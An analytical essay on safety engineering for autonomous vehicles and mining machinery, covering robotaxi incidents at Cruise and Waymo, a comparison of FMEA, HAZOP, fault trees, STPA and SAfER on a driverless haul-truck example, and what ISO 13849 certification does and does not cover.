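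It is uncertain whether any part departed from its specification. Losing track of the pedestrian could have been a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448 or a failure to meet a stated requirement. Pulling over after a minor collision is a sensible rule because it clears the lane, but it is dangerous unless the car is also required to stay still until it has accounted for everyone involved. Omitting that requirement was a specification mistake, so the dragging was systematic, even though the first collision would be hard to reproduce.

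In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall of 950 cars with the federal road safety regulator and updated their collision detection software so that a car would stay still after such a crash instead of pulling over. Regulators also revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). These measures affected only Cruise's fleet. Another developer that accepted the label "freak event" would have no reason to look for the same omission in its software. Staying still has risks too. Koopman and Widen point out that a car that immobilises itself to avoid a crash can block an ambulance or a fire engine.

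### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis operated by Waymo repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The cars had long had a feature that kept them from impeding priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

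The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method changed a different function. The fault came from combining them without a rule that gave priority to staying stopped for a school bus. It was introduced during modification, the phase that accounted for 20% of the incidents in HSE's old study of control systems.

Waymo estimated that all 3,067 affected vehicles had the defect, as expected of vehicles that share software. The first known event was on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed an update that prioritised remaining stationary. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour.

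On these facts, the failure is systematic. Whether it is also systemic depends on where the system's boundary is drawn, since a programmer would see two functions interacting and a city would see a fleet running faulty software.

The recall may not have identified the whole cause. Atlanta's schools had reported six cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), and the August release cannot explain any that happened before it. Cars also continued to pass buses after the update. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a question to a remote assistance agent, a person in Michigan who advises cars, about whether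 this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus.

That event had the same symptom as the earlier ones but a different immediate cause. The car had stopped and asked a remote person a question, which made human error possible. The remedy might be a second opinion, a clearer video feed, or a rule that no remote answer can override flashing lights the car has detected. That rule could leave cars stuck behind a bus with faulty lights. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

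In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo finished installing the update. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) also reports Waymo's response that it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That suggests later changes helped, though citations cover only the events that somebody recorded and pursued. "Cars pass stopped school buses" describes a symptom. If a company enters it in the hazard log as one software fault, it can close the entry when the update is complete, even though the remote assistance process can still lead cars to pass stopped buses.

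### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

Waymo's freeway service had a similar history. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to software that put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

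The measures taken after the Phoenix events would do little to stop a car from swerving through cones to avoid something else. Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow down when it detects a possible one. Freeway trips began to resume on 25 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department noted that the new incidents came after corrective actions for those in May (CBS News, 2026, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction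 zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets.

Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still developing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The company attributed the problem to unusual circumstances. The problem may have recurred either because the June update was incomplete or because the cars met a condition in November that nobody had anticipated. An incomplete update calls for another update, whereas new conditions that keep appearing call for a limit on where the cars may drive until such conditions become less frequent. California imposed the limit before knowing which explanation was right, which was reasonable when people are working in the closed lanes.

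### Waymo cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistance agent for confirmation before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in streets already congested.

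*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The backlog also delayed calls to the telephone line for emergency crews who needed a car moved. One dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

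A team that copes on normal days can fail abruptly once requests arrive faster than it can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agents can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive six, so cars wait only briefly. If a power cut raises the rate to 15 a minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes. One event produces all these requests, so they are not independent, and the stopped cars add to the congestion around the others.

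The power supply failed, but the cars followed their design. The event was systematic because the same power cut would stall them again if fleet size, rules and staffing stayed the same. Waymo had set up the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The cause arose during operation, when the fleet grew while the rule stayed the same, an example of what Leplat called asynchronous evolution. The event was also systemic because it took a fleet, a remote team and a city whose traffic lights were out to produce it.

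It was also foreseeable. In 2024, Koopman and Widen described an earlier mass stranding of robotaxis, attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile network, and asked what would happen if a disaster cut power to traffic signals.

Observers disagreed about what kind of failure it was. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars but an "operational management failure". Cyprus Mail reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued for regulation that would require backup remote operations. Bryant Walker Smith saw the problem as the definition of a safe stop. When a driverless car cannot continue, it should reach a stable state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants to add a minimum standard to that concept, so that not every halt would qualify.

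Waymo's main technical remedy was an update that gives the cars information about power cuts so that they cross dark signals more decisively. It also promised better emergency protocols and more training for first responders. In the invented example, an update that halved the requests would bring them down to 7.5 a minute and clear the queue, but the queue would return if the fleet then doubled. An earthquake or a flood could also cause a surge of requests unrelated to traffic lights. Classifying the event as a problem with dark signals would therefore leave its cause unaddressed, because the cars would still depend on a team whose capacity does not grow with the number of cars in difficulty.

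Another jam followed within seven months, after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. Heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) describes a line of Waymo cars at one junction that sat behind a disabled one instead of driving round it, and human drivers who were slow to realise that they had to overtake. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. This jam did not require traffic lights to fail, so programming the cars to handle power cuts would not have prepared them for it.

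### The answers compared

In the table, "both" means systematic and systemic. The Cruise entry refers to the dragging, and the school-bus entry refers to the fault that led to Waymo's 2025 recall.

| Incident | Did a part depart from its specification? | Would the same conditions reproduce it? | Where the cause entered | Remedy | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haul trucks, Western Australia | The communications trailer did; the trucks apparently did not | Yes for the restart; the danger also needs people nearby | Design of the override; recovery procedure | The listed causes point to suspending trucks before approach and a more redundant network | Both |
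| Uber, Tempe | The operator did not watch the road; the software mostly followed its design | Yes for the software's response; the death also needed an inattentive operator | Specification; management of testing | Revised software; recommendations to Uber and regulators | Both |
| Cruise dragging | Uncertain: the car lost track of the pedestrian | Yes, if a person is under the car and the sensors miss them | Specification of behaviour after a collision | Software update to keep a car still after such a crash; regulators revoked the permit; Cruise later closed | Systematic |
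| Waymo, school buses | No sign of it; two functions combined badly | Yes, in all 3,067 cars | Modification | Software update; cars continued to pass buses, at least once after a wrong remote answer | Systematic; also systemic if the boundary is drawn inside the software |
| Waymo, power cut | The city's power supply did; the cars did not | Yes, with the same fleet size, rules and staffing | Operation: the fleet outgrew a confirmation rule | Information about power cuts for the cars; revised emergency protocols | Both |

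## Finding hazards: analysis of parts and analysis of interactions

In a hazard analysis, engineers try to list the ways a machine could cause harm before it does, and what they find depends partly on their method. Some methods start with the machine's parts and how each could fail. Others start with the commands and information that pass between machines and people, which is where several of the haul-truck and robotaxi incidents began.

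The difference is easiest to see in one function of the driverless haul truck, stopping for a vehicle with a person in it. Mines have good reason to analyse this function. In 2015 a driverless haul truck and a water cart collided, and the cart's driver suffered minor injuries, a case cited by Hassall, Seligmann and colleagues in *Human-system integration risk assessment for automation in mining*.

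### FMEA: the parts and their failures

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes it in five steps. The analysts divide the system into parts, including software, and write down what each part has to do. For each part, they list the ways it can fail, with the cause and effect of each. They then rate the risk and choose countermeasures. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the next level up. For example, a broken spring keeps a valve shut, the shut valve keeps pressure from the brakes, and without pressure the brakes don't stop the truck.

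The ratings for severity, probability of occurrence and detection each run from 1 to 5. A detection rating of 5 means existing checks are least likely to catch the failure. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 125. The table has three sample rows for the haul truck, with invented ratings.

| Part and its function | Failure mode and cause | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
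|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle sensor: detect a vehicle at 45 metres | Detects it only at 25 metres, because of mud on the lens | Truck brakes too late and hits the vehicle | Test against a fixed marker at the start of each shift | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| Brake valve: pass pressure to the brakes | Passes too little pressure, because of wear | Truck slows less than commanded | Pressure sensor behind the valve | 5 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
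| Control computer: command the brakes | Stops running, because of a power loss | Truck continues without control | Separate timer that applies the brakes if the computer goes silent | 5 | 2 | 1 | 10 |

The muddy sensor ranks first. If the supplier fits a lens washer that lowers the occurrence rating to 1, the sensor's number falls to 15 and the valve moves to the top. The computer row resembles an example in *A Safety Framework to Assess Autonomous Construction and Mining Equipment* (Brosque and Halder, 2024), where the remedy is to require the truck to detect the loss of its computer and stop immediately. Brosque and Halder work for SafeAI, a company that converts mining vehicles to drive themselves.

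The priority number is only a rough guide because the ratings are ranks. On the scale that Sulaman and colleagues use, an occurrence rating of 1 means a probability of 0.01% and a rating of 5 means 50%. A failure rated 5 is 5,000 times as likely as one rated 1, but its priority number is only five times as high if their other ratings are equal. A catastrophic failure with a 0.01% chance therefore ties with a harmless one with a 50% chance if they are equally easy to detect. The paper's detection scale also runs the opposite way from the one in the table, with 5 for causes that existing checks are very likely to find, so using it as printed would move easily detected failures up the list.

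The table has no row for the watered road, because the sensor, the valve and the computer all work there. An analyst could include the hazard by listing the tyres, giving them the function of gripping the road, and entering "too little grip" as a failure mode caused by a wet surface. But nothing in the five steps would prompt this, since the tyres meet their specification. The row would also direct attention to the tyres, when the people who water the road and set the speed limit could fix the problem most simply.

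### Fault trees and guidewords

Sulaman and colleagues note that FMEA covers only single causes of an effect. Fault tree analysis covers combinations of causes. Analysts start with one unwanted event, such as the truck failing to stop for a vehicle, and work out what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and so on. They join the causes with "or" where any one is enough and "and" where all must occur together.

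Suppose the sensor misses a vehicle once in 10,000 stops, the main brakes fail once in 10,000 and the backup brakes fail once in 1,000. The truck fails to stop if the sensor misses the vehicle, or if the main and backup brakes both fail. If the failures are independent, both sets of brakes fail together once in 10 million stops, so the sensor causes about a thousand times as many failed stops. A third set of brakes would therefore add cost and prevent almost no failed stops. A fault tree can also include a branch in which nothing has failed, such as "road wet and speed above 36 km/h", but only if the analyst thinks of that combination.

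A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) prompts the analysts more. Engineers developed it in the early 1960s for chemical plants, according to *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023). A team, usually of five or six people and a leader, combines each intended behaviour of the system with guidewords to find deviations. *Controlling interactions with other systems* (Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat) applies the guidewords "no", "more", "late" and "incorrect" to a quarry where autonomous haulers work alongside a loader and an excavator with human operators.

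On the haul road, the team could start with the position message that each manned vehicle sends to the trucks. The guideword "no" leads to a vehicle whose transmitter is off. "Late" leads to a message that is three seconds old, by which time a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h is 33 metres from its reported position. "Incorrect" leads to a message with the wrong position. If the team also applied "less" to the truck's deceleration, somebody would probably mention wet roads. HAZOP therefore has a better chance than FMEA of finding the watered-road hazard, even though it isn't designed around interactions.

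Heikkilä and colleagues point out that HAZOP treats accidents as the result of deviations from the design intent, so it doesn't help a team find hazards in the intended behaviour. The two trucks in Western Australia that drove off during recovery resumed their last command when the safety bubble disappeared, as their designers apparently intended, so a team looking for deviations could overlook that restart.

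### STPA: commands, feedback and context

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method based on STAMP, Leveson's theory that accidents result from inadequate control. *Safety Verification for Autonomous Ships* (Rokseth, Haugen and Utne, 2019) summarises its four steps: define the accidents and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could occur.

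For the haul truck, the losses to prevent are death, injury and damage to vehicles. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system, such as "a truck is travelling too fast to stop within the distance its sensors cover", rather than the condition of one part, such as a worn valve. Reversing this hazard gives the first constraint, that a truck must always be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover.

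The analysts then draw the control structure. Each controller is a box, with the highest authority at the top, and arrows show commands going down and feedback coming up. The table lists what such a drawing contains for the haul road.

| Controller | Commands or actions | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control room | Sets speed limits, closes roads | Dispatch system | Truck positions, alarms, radio calls |
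| Dispatch system | Sends routes and speed limits | Each truck's driving software | Each truck's position and speed |
| Driving software | Accelerates and brakes | The truck | Speed, position, distance to obstacles |
| Road crew | Waters the road | The road surface | The amount of dust in the air |

The drawing already shows a possible hazard, because the road crew changes how well the trucks can brake but no arrow runs from the crew to anyone who sets truck speeds.

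In the third step, the analysts check each control action for four ways it could be unsafe: the controller does not provide it when it is needed, provides it when doing so causes a hazard, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or applies it for too long. The sample below covers three actions.

| Control action | Not provided | Provided | Wrong time or order | Too short or too long |
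|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving software brakes for a vehicle | The truck does not brake for a vehicle in its path | The truck brakes hard for a false obstacle with a manned vehicle close behind | The truck brakes when the vehicle is already nearer than its stopping distance | The truck releases the brakes before it has stopped |
| Road crew waters the road | Dust hides vehicles from the sensors | The crew waters a road where the trucks' limit is 40 km/h | The crew waters the road before the control room lowers the limit | The crew sprays until water pools on the surface |
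| Control room lowers the speed limit | The limit stays at 40 km/h on a wet road | The limit drops for some trucks only, and a faster one closes on a slower one | The limit drops after trucks have entered the wet section | The limit returns to normal before the road is dry |

Most of these entries involve no fault in the equipment. Several actions are safe in one context and dangerous in another, so a complete entry has to name the context. Rokseth, Haugen and Utne give the example of an autonomous ship in difficulty that hands control to an operator on shore. This is normally a sensible fallback, but if the ship does it while avoiding a collision, the operator may be unable to find a safe course.

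The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could happen. For the watered road, the scenario starts with a crew that follows its dust-control schedule. Nobody tells the control room, the dispatch system keeps the 40 km/h limit, and the driving software still assumes dry-road braking. The truck then meets a parked vehicle and cannot stop in time. Three constraints follow from this scenario:

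- The crew must report a section of road before spraying it.
- The dispatch system must lower the limit on that section until someone confirms that it is dry.
- A truck that slows less than expected must reduce its speed and alert the control room.

The analysts can then look for ways each constraint might fail, as Rokseth, Haugen and Utne do for the ship. If the mine automates the crew's report by tracking the water cart, the cart's transmitter could drop out and the dispatch system would treat the road as dry. The mine could deal with that by treating any road the cart might have reached as wet until the cart's position is known again.

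The scenarios can also be used to design tests. *Integration Test Procedures for a Collision Avoidance Decision Support System Using STPA* (Dugan, Skjetne and colleagues, 2023) studied a system that recommends evasive turns to a ship's officers. Its stability computer limits how sharply the ship may turn, using an estimate of the ship's stability that an officer enters before the voyage. The system cannot measure the true stability, so if the estimate is too high, the computer allows too sharp a turn and the ship heels dangerously. The paper therefore proposes simulations with different ratios of estimated to actual stability. The truck's software similarly cannot measure the tires' grip on the road. A tester could keep the software's assumed deceleration at 3 m/s² and reduce the real one step by step to 1.5 m/s², to find the deceleration at which the truck first fails to stop in time.

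### How much depends on the drawing

If the analysts leave the road crew out of the drawing, the table will have no rows for watering. They might still identify the wet surface, since a loss scenario for late braking could include a wrong stored value for grip. But they would then see weather as the likely cause and place no constraint on the crew.

Brosque and Halder's STPA analysis of a haul truck at SafeAI's proving ground in California shows where a supplier might put the boundary. For the action "stop for obstacle", they list four unsafe cases: the truck doesn't stop, accelerates, stops too late or applies the wrong brake. They trace the failure to stop to five causes in the truck's perception software, such as not identifying the obstacle. The resulting requirements include detecting stationary equipment between 80 and 40 metres ahead and keeping at least 20 metres from obstacles.

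The road surface appears elsewhere in their work, in the list of conditions in which the truck may operate. The surface is loose gravel, and the list excludes icy, flooded or muddy ground. Excluding such ground is a legitimate way to control a hazard, provided that somebody decides each day whether freshly watered gravel counts as muddy. The site also has a speed limit of 15 miles per hour (24 km/h). At that speed, with the reaction time and wet-road braking of the invented haul-road example, a truck would stop in about 22 metres. If it detected a vehicle at 40 metres, it would stop 18 metres away, which is 2 metres closer than the 20-metre rule allows but far from a collision.

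The Queensland study provides a more direct test, because one of its workshops applied several methods to driverless haulage. The STPA group's diagram included the control room operator, the central control system and the operator of the machine that loads the trucks, but no road crew. Their table covers creating a loading bay and pausing a truck before someone approaches it, but not wet roads. Earlier that day, the group had used an ordinary brainstorming method and listed "slippery ground conditions" as a cause of collisions between driverless trucks and manned vehicles. The workshop's scope document also named overwatering and loss of traction as a concern if the mine introduced driverless water carts. The group therefore knew about the hazard, but STPA did not lead them to identify it.

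That result is only weak evidence against STPA, since the group had about 75 minutes to learn and apply the method and did not finish. But it shows that STPA finds only the interactions that somebody draws. A mine is more likely to include the ones that matter if it lists everyone who changes the road as well as everything that commands the truck.

### Four methods in three mining workshops

Hassall and colleagues compared two traditional methods, hazard identification (HAZID) and FMECA, with STPA and Strategies Analysis for Enhancing Resilience (SAfER). HAZID is a guided discussion of unwanted events, their causes and their consequences. FMECA is FMEA with a ranking of how critical each failure is. In SAfER, analysts list the information people need to judge whether a situation is safe, then the ways people might plausibly respond, such as guessing, following procedure or copying a colleague.

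The researchers held three one-day workshops in 2021, each with eight or nine people from industry. The workshops covered driverless haulage, automated longwall mining (in which a machine cuts coal along a long underground face), and the remote control of a coal processing plant. Afterward, participants rated each method from 1 to 5. The averages below exclude haulage, for which the researchers did not collect ratings, and are based on seven to nine answers for each method on each question.

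| Question | HAZID | FMECA | SAfER | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of learning | 3.78 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Identifying threats | 4.00 | 3.71 | 4.25 | 4.13 |
| Assessing the size of impacts | 3.89 | 3.63 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Deciding what to do | 3.44 | 3.75 | 4.13 | 3.88 |
| Overall effectiveness (last three questions) | 3.78 | 3.70 | 3.96 | 3.83 |

SAfER scored highest for identifying threats and HAZID for assessing impacts, though the study's abstract reverses these findings. Participants found the newer methods, SAfER and STPA, harder to learn, which is unsurprising because none had training in them and about half had training in the two traditional methods.

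The differences in overall effectiveness are too small to support a ranking. Eight people answered three questions each about SAfER and STPA. The gap between 3.96 and 3.83 amounts to three points across 24 answers, so one participant scoring each question a point higher could have closed it. Hassall and colleagues also measured how far participants agreed, and found the closest agreement about STPA's effectiveness. On identifying threats, the figures match seven people choosing 4 and one choosing 5. The researchers suggest that STPA might come out ahead in a larger study, which is possible, but eight similar answers are weak evidence for it.

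Another problem is that the survey measured opinions about the methods, not the hazards each one found. All three workshops followed the same agenda, with HAZID in the morning and STPA last, so each group began STPA after discussing the same system for most of a day. The earlier discussion could have given them hazards to draw on, or tired them. The researchers report that each method produced similar information.

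Some of the written output is more informative than the ratings. In the haulage workshop, the SAfER group noted that somebody must monitor the road conditions and check that truck speeds suit them. This is close to the missing constraint on the watered road, and the group found it by considering what information people need. The researchers conclude that no single method is enough and propose a hybrid. Analysts would first draw the interactions, as in STPA. For a new system, they would then fill in an FMECA table whose rows are control actions instead of parts, and for an existing one they would use HAZID. They would combine either method with a refined version of SAfER that also records the causes and consequences of people's responses and ranks the risks. On the haul road, the FMECA table would include "control room lowers the speed limit" as a row, with "not done, because the crew did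 not report" as a failure mode.

### Comparisons on ships, cars and container carriers

The strongest criticism of FMEA comes from shipping. Some ships hold their position by dynamic positioning, in which a computer continuously adjusts the thrusters to counter wind and current. Classification companies, which set technical rules for ships, all require an FMEA of these systems, mainly to demonstrate redundancy, meaning that no single failure makes the ship lose its position.

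*Verification of Dynamic Positioning Systems* (Rokseth, 2016), a presentation, reports a case study that compared STPA with a standard industry FMEA. The FMEA did not cover software or operators, and it could not show whether the requirements themselves were safe or account for cases where the ship loses its position although nothing has failed. STPA covered all of these, and analysts could start it before detailed design documents existed. Both methods could find single failures that lead to an accident. FMEA was better for systematically reviewing the design documents and verifying that the design met its requirements, so Rokseth recommended using both.

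The full study, *A systems approach to risk analysis of maritime operations* (Rokseth, Utne and Vinnem, 2017), found that factors such as errors in software requirements, late decisions and poor coordination between decision makers can also violate safety constraints. It concluded that FMEA, sea trials and tests of the control computer against a simulated ship are together insufficient. Puisa (2019), in *Development of functional safety requirements for DP driven servicing of wind turbines*, similarly considers FMEA helpful for building in redundancy but not for preventing faults in control software. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the FMEA, because it was written to prove redundancy and the researchers judged it partly on other matters. Still, it was the analysis the industry required, so its gaps also weakened the industry's checks on these ships.

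Sulaman and colleagues, however, found that STPA and FMEA gave similar results for a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and then brakes if the driver doesn't respond. They had first analysed the system with STPA in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA*, where they identified 14 inadequate control commands or events in the first step and judged the effort moderate.

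The car study probably differs from the ship study because its FMEA included software causes, such as programming defects, errors at the interfaces between parts, and missed time limits, and because the system was almost entirely within one vehicle. A supplier's FMEA of the truck's braking software might do equally well under the same conditions, but it would not cover the water cart.

Heikkilä and colleagues compared STPA with HAZOP on autonomous carriers that move containers around a port, on roads they share with trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. Three researchers carried out the STPA and two others the HAZOP, using the same system description and taking about the same time. The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, because HAZOP's guidewords resemble STPA's four types of unsafe control action. Both methods worked well for commands given late or in the wrong order. STPA gave more support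 for analysing hazards in the intended behaviour and the effects of surroundings such as weather, and for checking whether a machine had carried out a command. HAZOP was more flexible, since a team can add its own guidewords, although this team found no new ones for autonomy.

| Comparison | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hassall and colleagues | Haul trucks, longwall mining, coal plant | Similar information from four methods; ratings too close to rank them |
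| Rokseth, Utne and Vinnem | Ship's dynamic positioning | STPA covered software, people and coordination, which the required FMEA did not |
| Sulaman and colleagues | Car's collision avoidance | FMEA that included software gave results similar to STPA's |
| Heikkilä and colleagues | Autonomous container carriers | HAZOP and STPA found mostly similar scenarios; STPA also covered hazards in intended behaviour |

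STPA had its clearest advantage over an analysis confined to hardware failures, and a smaller one where the alternative already included software or prompted the analysts to think about timing. A mine with a good HAZOP of its trucks therefore has less to gain from repeating the exercise with STPA than a mine with only a list of component failures. Both mines should check whether their analysis included the road crew, the control room and the contractors.

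None of these studies can fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people using it. In the port study, different researchers applied each method, so a difference in the results could come from the researchers. In the car study, the group that did the FMEA had already analysed the system once and could have carried ideas over. The ideal experiment would give several independent teams the same system, assign methods at random, and compare the teams' lists with the problems that occurred in service, which could take years.

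### Recent attempts to fill the gaps

Newer work mostly combines methods. *Towards safe human–machine interaction in remotely controlled ships* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that STPA identifies what an operator might do wrong but is weak on the mental and organisational reasons. It adds the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a scheme from accident investigation that sorts human error into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that led to it, the supervision, and the organisation.

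In the haul-road example, STPA produces the entry "the control room does not lower the speed limit on a wet road". The added scheme would prompt the analysts to look for causes at several levels, each of which suggests a different remedy. Perhaps the operator missed the crew's radio call because of a flood of alarms, the supervisor had assigned one person to watch two pits, and the company had frozen hiring.

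STPA treats operators the same way as software, which Rokseth's presentation lists as an advantage and Zhang and colleagues identify as a limitation. Both views are reasonable, because treating people as controllers includes them in an analysis that would otherwise omit them, but people get tired and lose trust in alarms, and software doesn't. Leveson's theory includes management, so a thorough STPA could also reach the supervisor and the company. The added scheme makes this depend less on the analyst's persistence. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate their framework on a case study of a remotely controlled ship with crew on board. This shows that the framework is usable, but not how many more hazards it would find than STPA alone.

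Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, extend the idea of failure modes to interactions. They draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, mark every point where one passes information to the other, and list how each exchange could fail. Their example is an imaginary system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. The recommendation might change too often, or be too hard to understand in the time available. A controller who repeatedly faces these problems may start to ignore the system or accept its advice without understanding it.

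Some of the failure modes listed by Larwood and colleagues suit the haul road. For example, they call an output unstable if a small change in the input produces a large change in the response. Suppose the trucks report a road as wet whenever grip falls below a threshold. As the road dried, the reports would flicker between wet and dry, and the speed limit would change every few seconds. A common solution is to use two thresholds, so that the lower speed limit stays in force until grip is well above the value that triggered it. Larwood and colleagues do not claim that their list is exhaustive, and an imaginary example cannot show how well it would work on a real system.

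### Ranking hazards and judging when the list is complete

Like the theory behind it, STPA gives no probabilities, so its list of unsafe control actions is not ranked by urgency. FMEA's priority numbers give a ranking, but it can be badly wrong. For hazards that matter, it is better to estimate frequencies directly, even if the estimates are crude.

Suppose trucks come upon a stationary vehicle at full speed ten times a year, and the road is freshly watered 5% of the time. If the two are independent, a truck meets a vehicle on a wet road once every two years and, on the invented figures, hits it. Suppose also that the brakes fail in 0.44% of stops, the figure for a single brake channel with yearly tests. They would then fail in one of these stops about once every 23 years, so the watering should take clear priority.

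The assumption of independence makes the watering look safer than it is. The water cart is the vehicle most likely to be standing on a freshly watered road. If most of the ten encounters involve the cart at work, the rate could be several times higher. STPA's diagram of the road crew would help an analyst notice that wet roads and standing vehicles occur together, though STPA would not produce the rate itself.

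The boundary also limits the list. Dugan and colleagues considered only turns as evasive manoeuvres, and excluded slowing down and deliberate attacks, to keep their analysis manageable. Such limits are necessary, and they stated theirs openly, but a reader who sees only the final list of hazards could think it covers everything the ship might do. For the haul road, an analysis that covers only the mine's own staff would miss contractors who park where no employee would.

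The size of the table also limits the analysis. The haul road sample has three control actions and 12 entries. A full drawing with 50 actions would have 200 entries and, with five loss scenarios per entry, 1,000 scenarios to check. A language model could draft much of the analysis quickly and might suggest a controller that the analysts had forgotten. But people who know the site would still have to check whether the drawing matches the mine, including unwritten habits such as drivers pulling out close in front of trucks that always stop.

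Neither FMEA nor STPA can show that its list is complete. DNV criticises FMEA for relying on practitioners' past experience of problems, which is little help with new technology. DNV acknowledges that its own preferred approach, based on models of the whole system, does not guarantee that analysts will find every problem either. According to Heikkilä and colleagues, the STPA handbook claims that its four types of unsafe control action are a complete set. Even if that is right, it applies only to the actions in the drawing, and analysts may still miss contexts in which an action is unsafe.

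A mine could at least estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams search independently. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team has found 60% of the first team's hazards. If its 24 hazards are also 60% of all the hazards, the total is 40. The two lists together contain 36, so about four hazards remain unfound. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

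The port study had two teams analyse the same system, which would have suited this, but its researchers compared the methods qualitatively. The estimate would also be too low if some hazards are hard for everybody to find, since both teams would tend to miss the same ones. Two teams at Shell before the Moerdijk explosion would probably both have missed the reaction that caused it, and their close agreement would have been falsely reassuring.

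## What certification of autonomous machinery covers

Once a mine has listed its hazards and chosen controls for them, workers, buyers and regulators want evidence that the controls work, and certificates supply some of it. A certificate is a statement that a defined product met defined requirements when it was assessed, so its value depends on who assessed it and what they counted as part of the product. At a mine with driverless haul trucks, the assessment can cover a component, a truck or the working site.

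| Boundary | Example | Who vouches for it | Who relies on it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component | A brake controller rated for SIL 2 functions | An independent certifier | The truck's builder | Whether the builder uses the controller correctly |
| Machine | The CE marking on a truck sold in the European Union | The manufacturer, sometimes with an independent body | The buyer and national authorities | How the mine will use the truck |
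| Site | The risk assessment for the roads where the trucks run | The mine operator | Workers and the mining regulator | Whatever changes afterwards |

Most formal certification covers components and machines. It mainly confirms that the builder has controlled random and systematic failures in the control system. The mine operator or the integrator, the company that combines equipment from several suppliers, is responsible for interactions at the site.

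### Standards for the control system

ISO 13849, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades each safety function by performance level, from *a* to *e*. Level *d* allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, the same range as SIL 2. To claim it, a builder needs diagnostics, reliable parts and a suitable structure, typically two channels so that one fault does not disable the function. The design must score at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of measures against common-cause failure. The standard also has requirements for systematic failures and software development. IEC 62061 takes a similar approach but uses SILs.

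Both standards apply once somebody has decided what the safety function must do. ISO 13849 does not specify which functions a particular machine needs. A builder could therefore require the truck to brake for any vehicle within 45 metres, show that this function meets level *d*, and receive an accurate certificate for a truck that cannot stop in time on the watered road.

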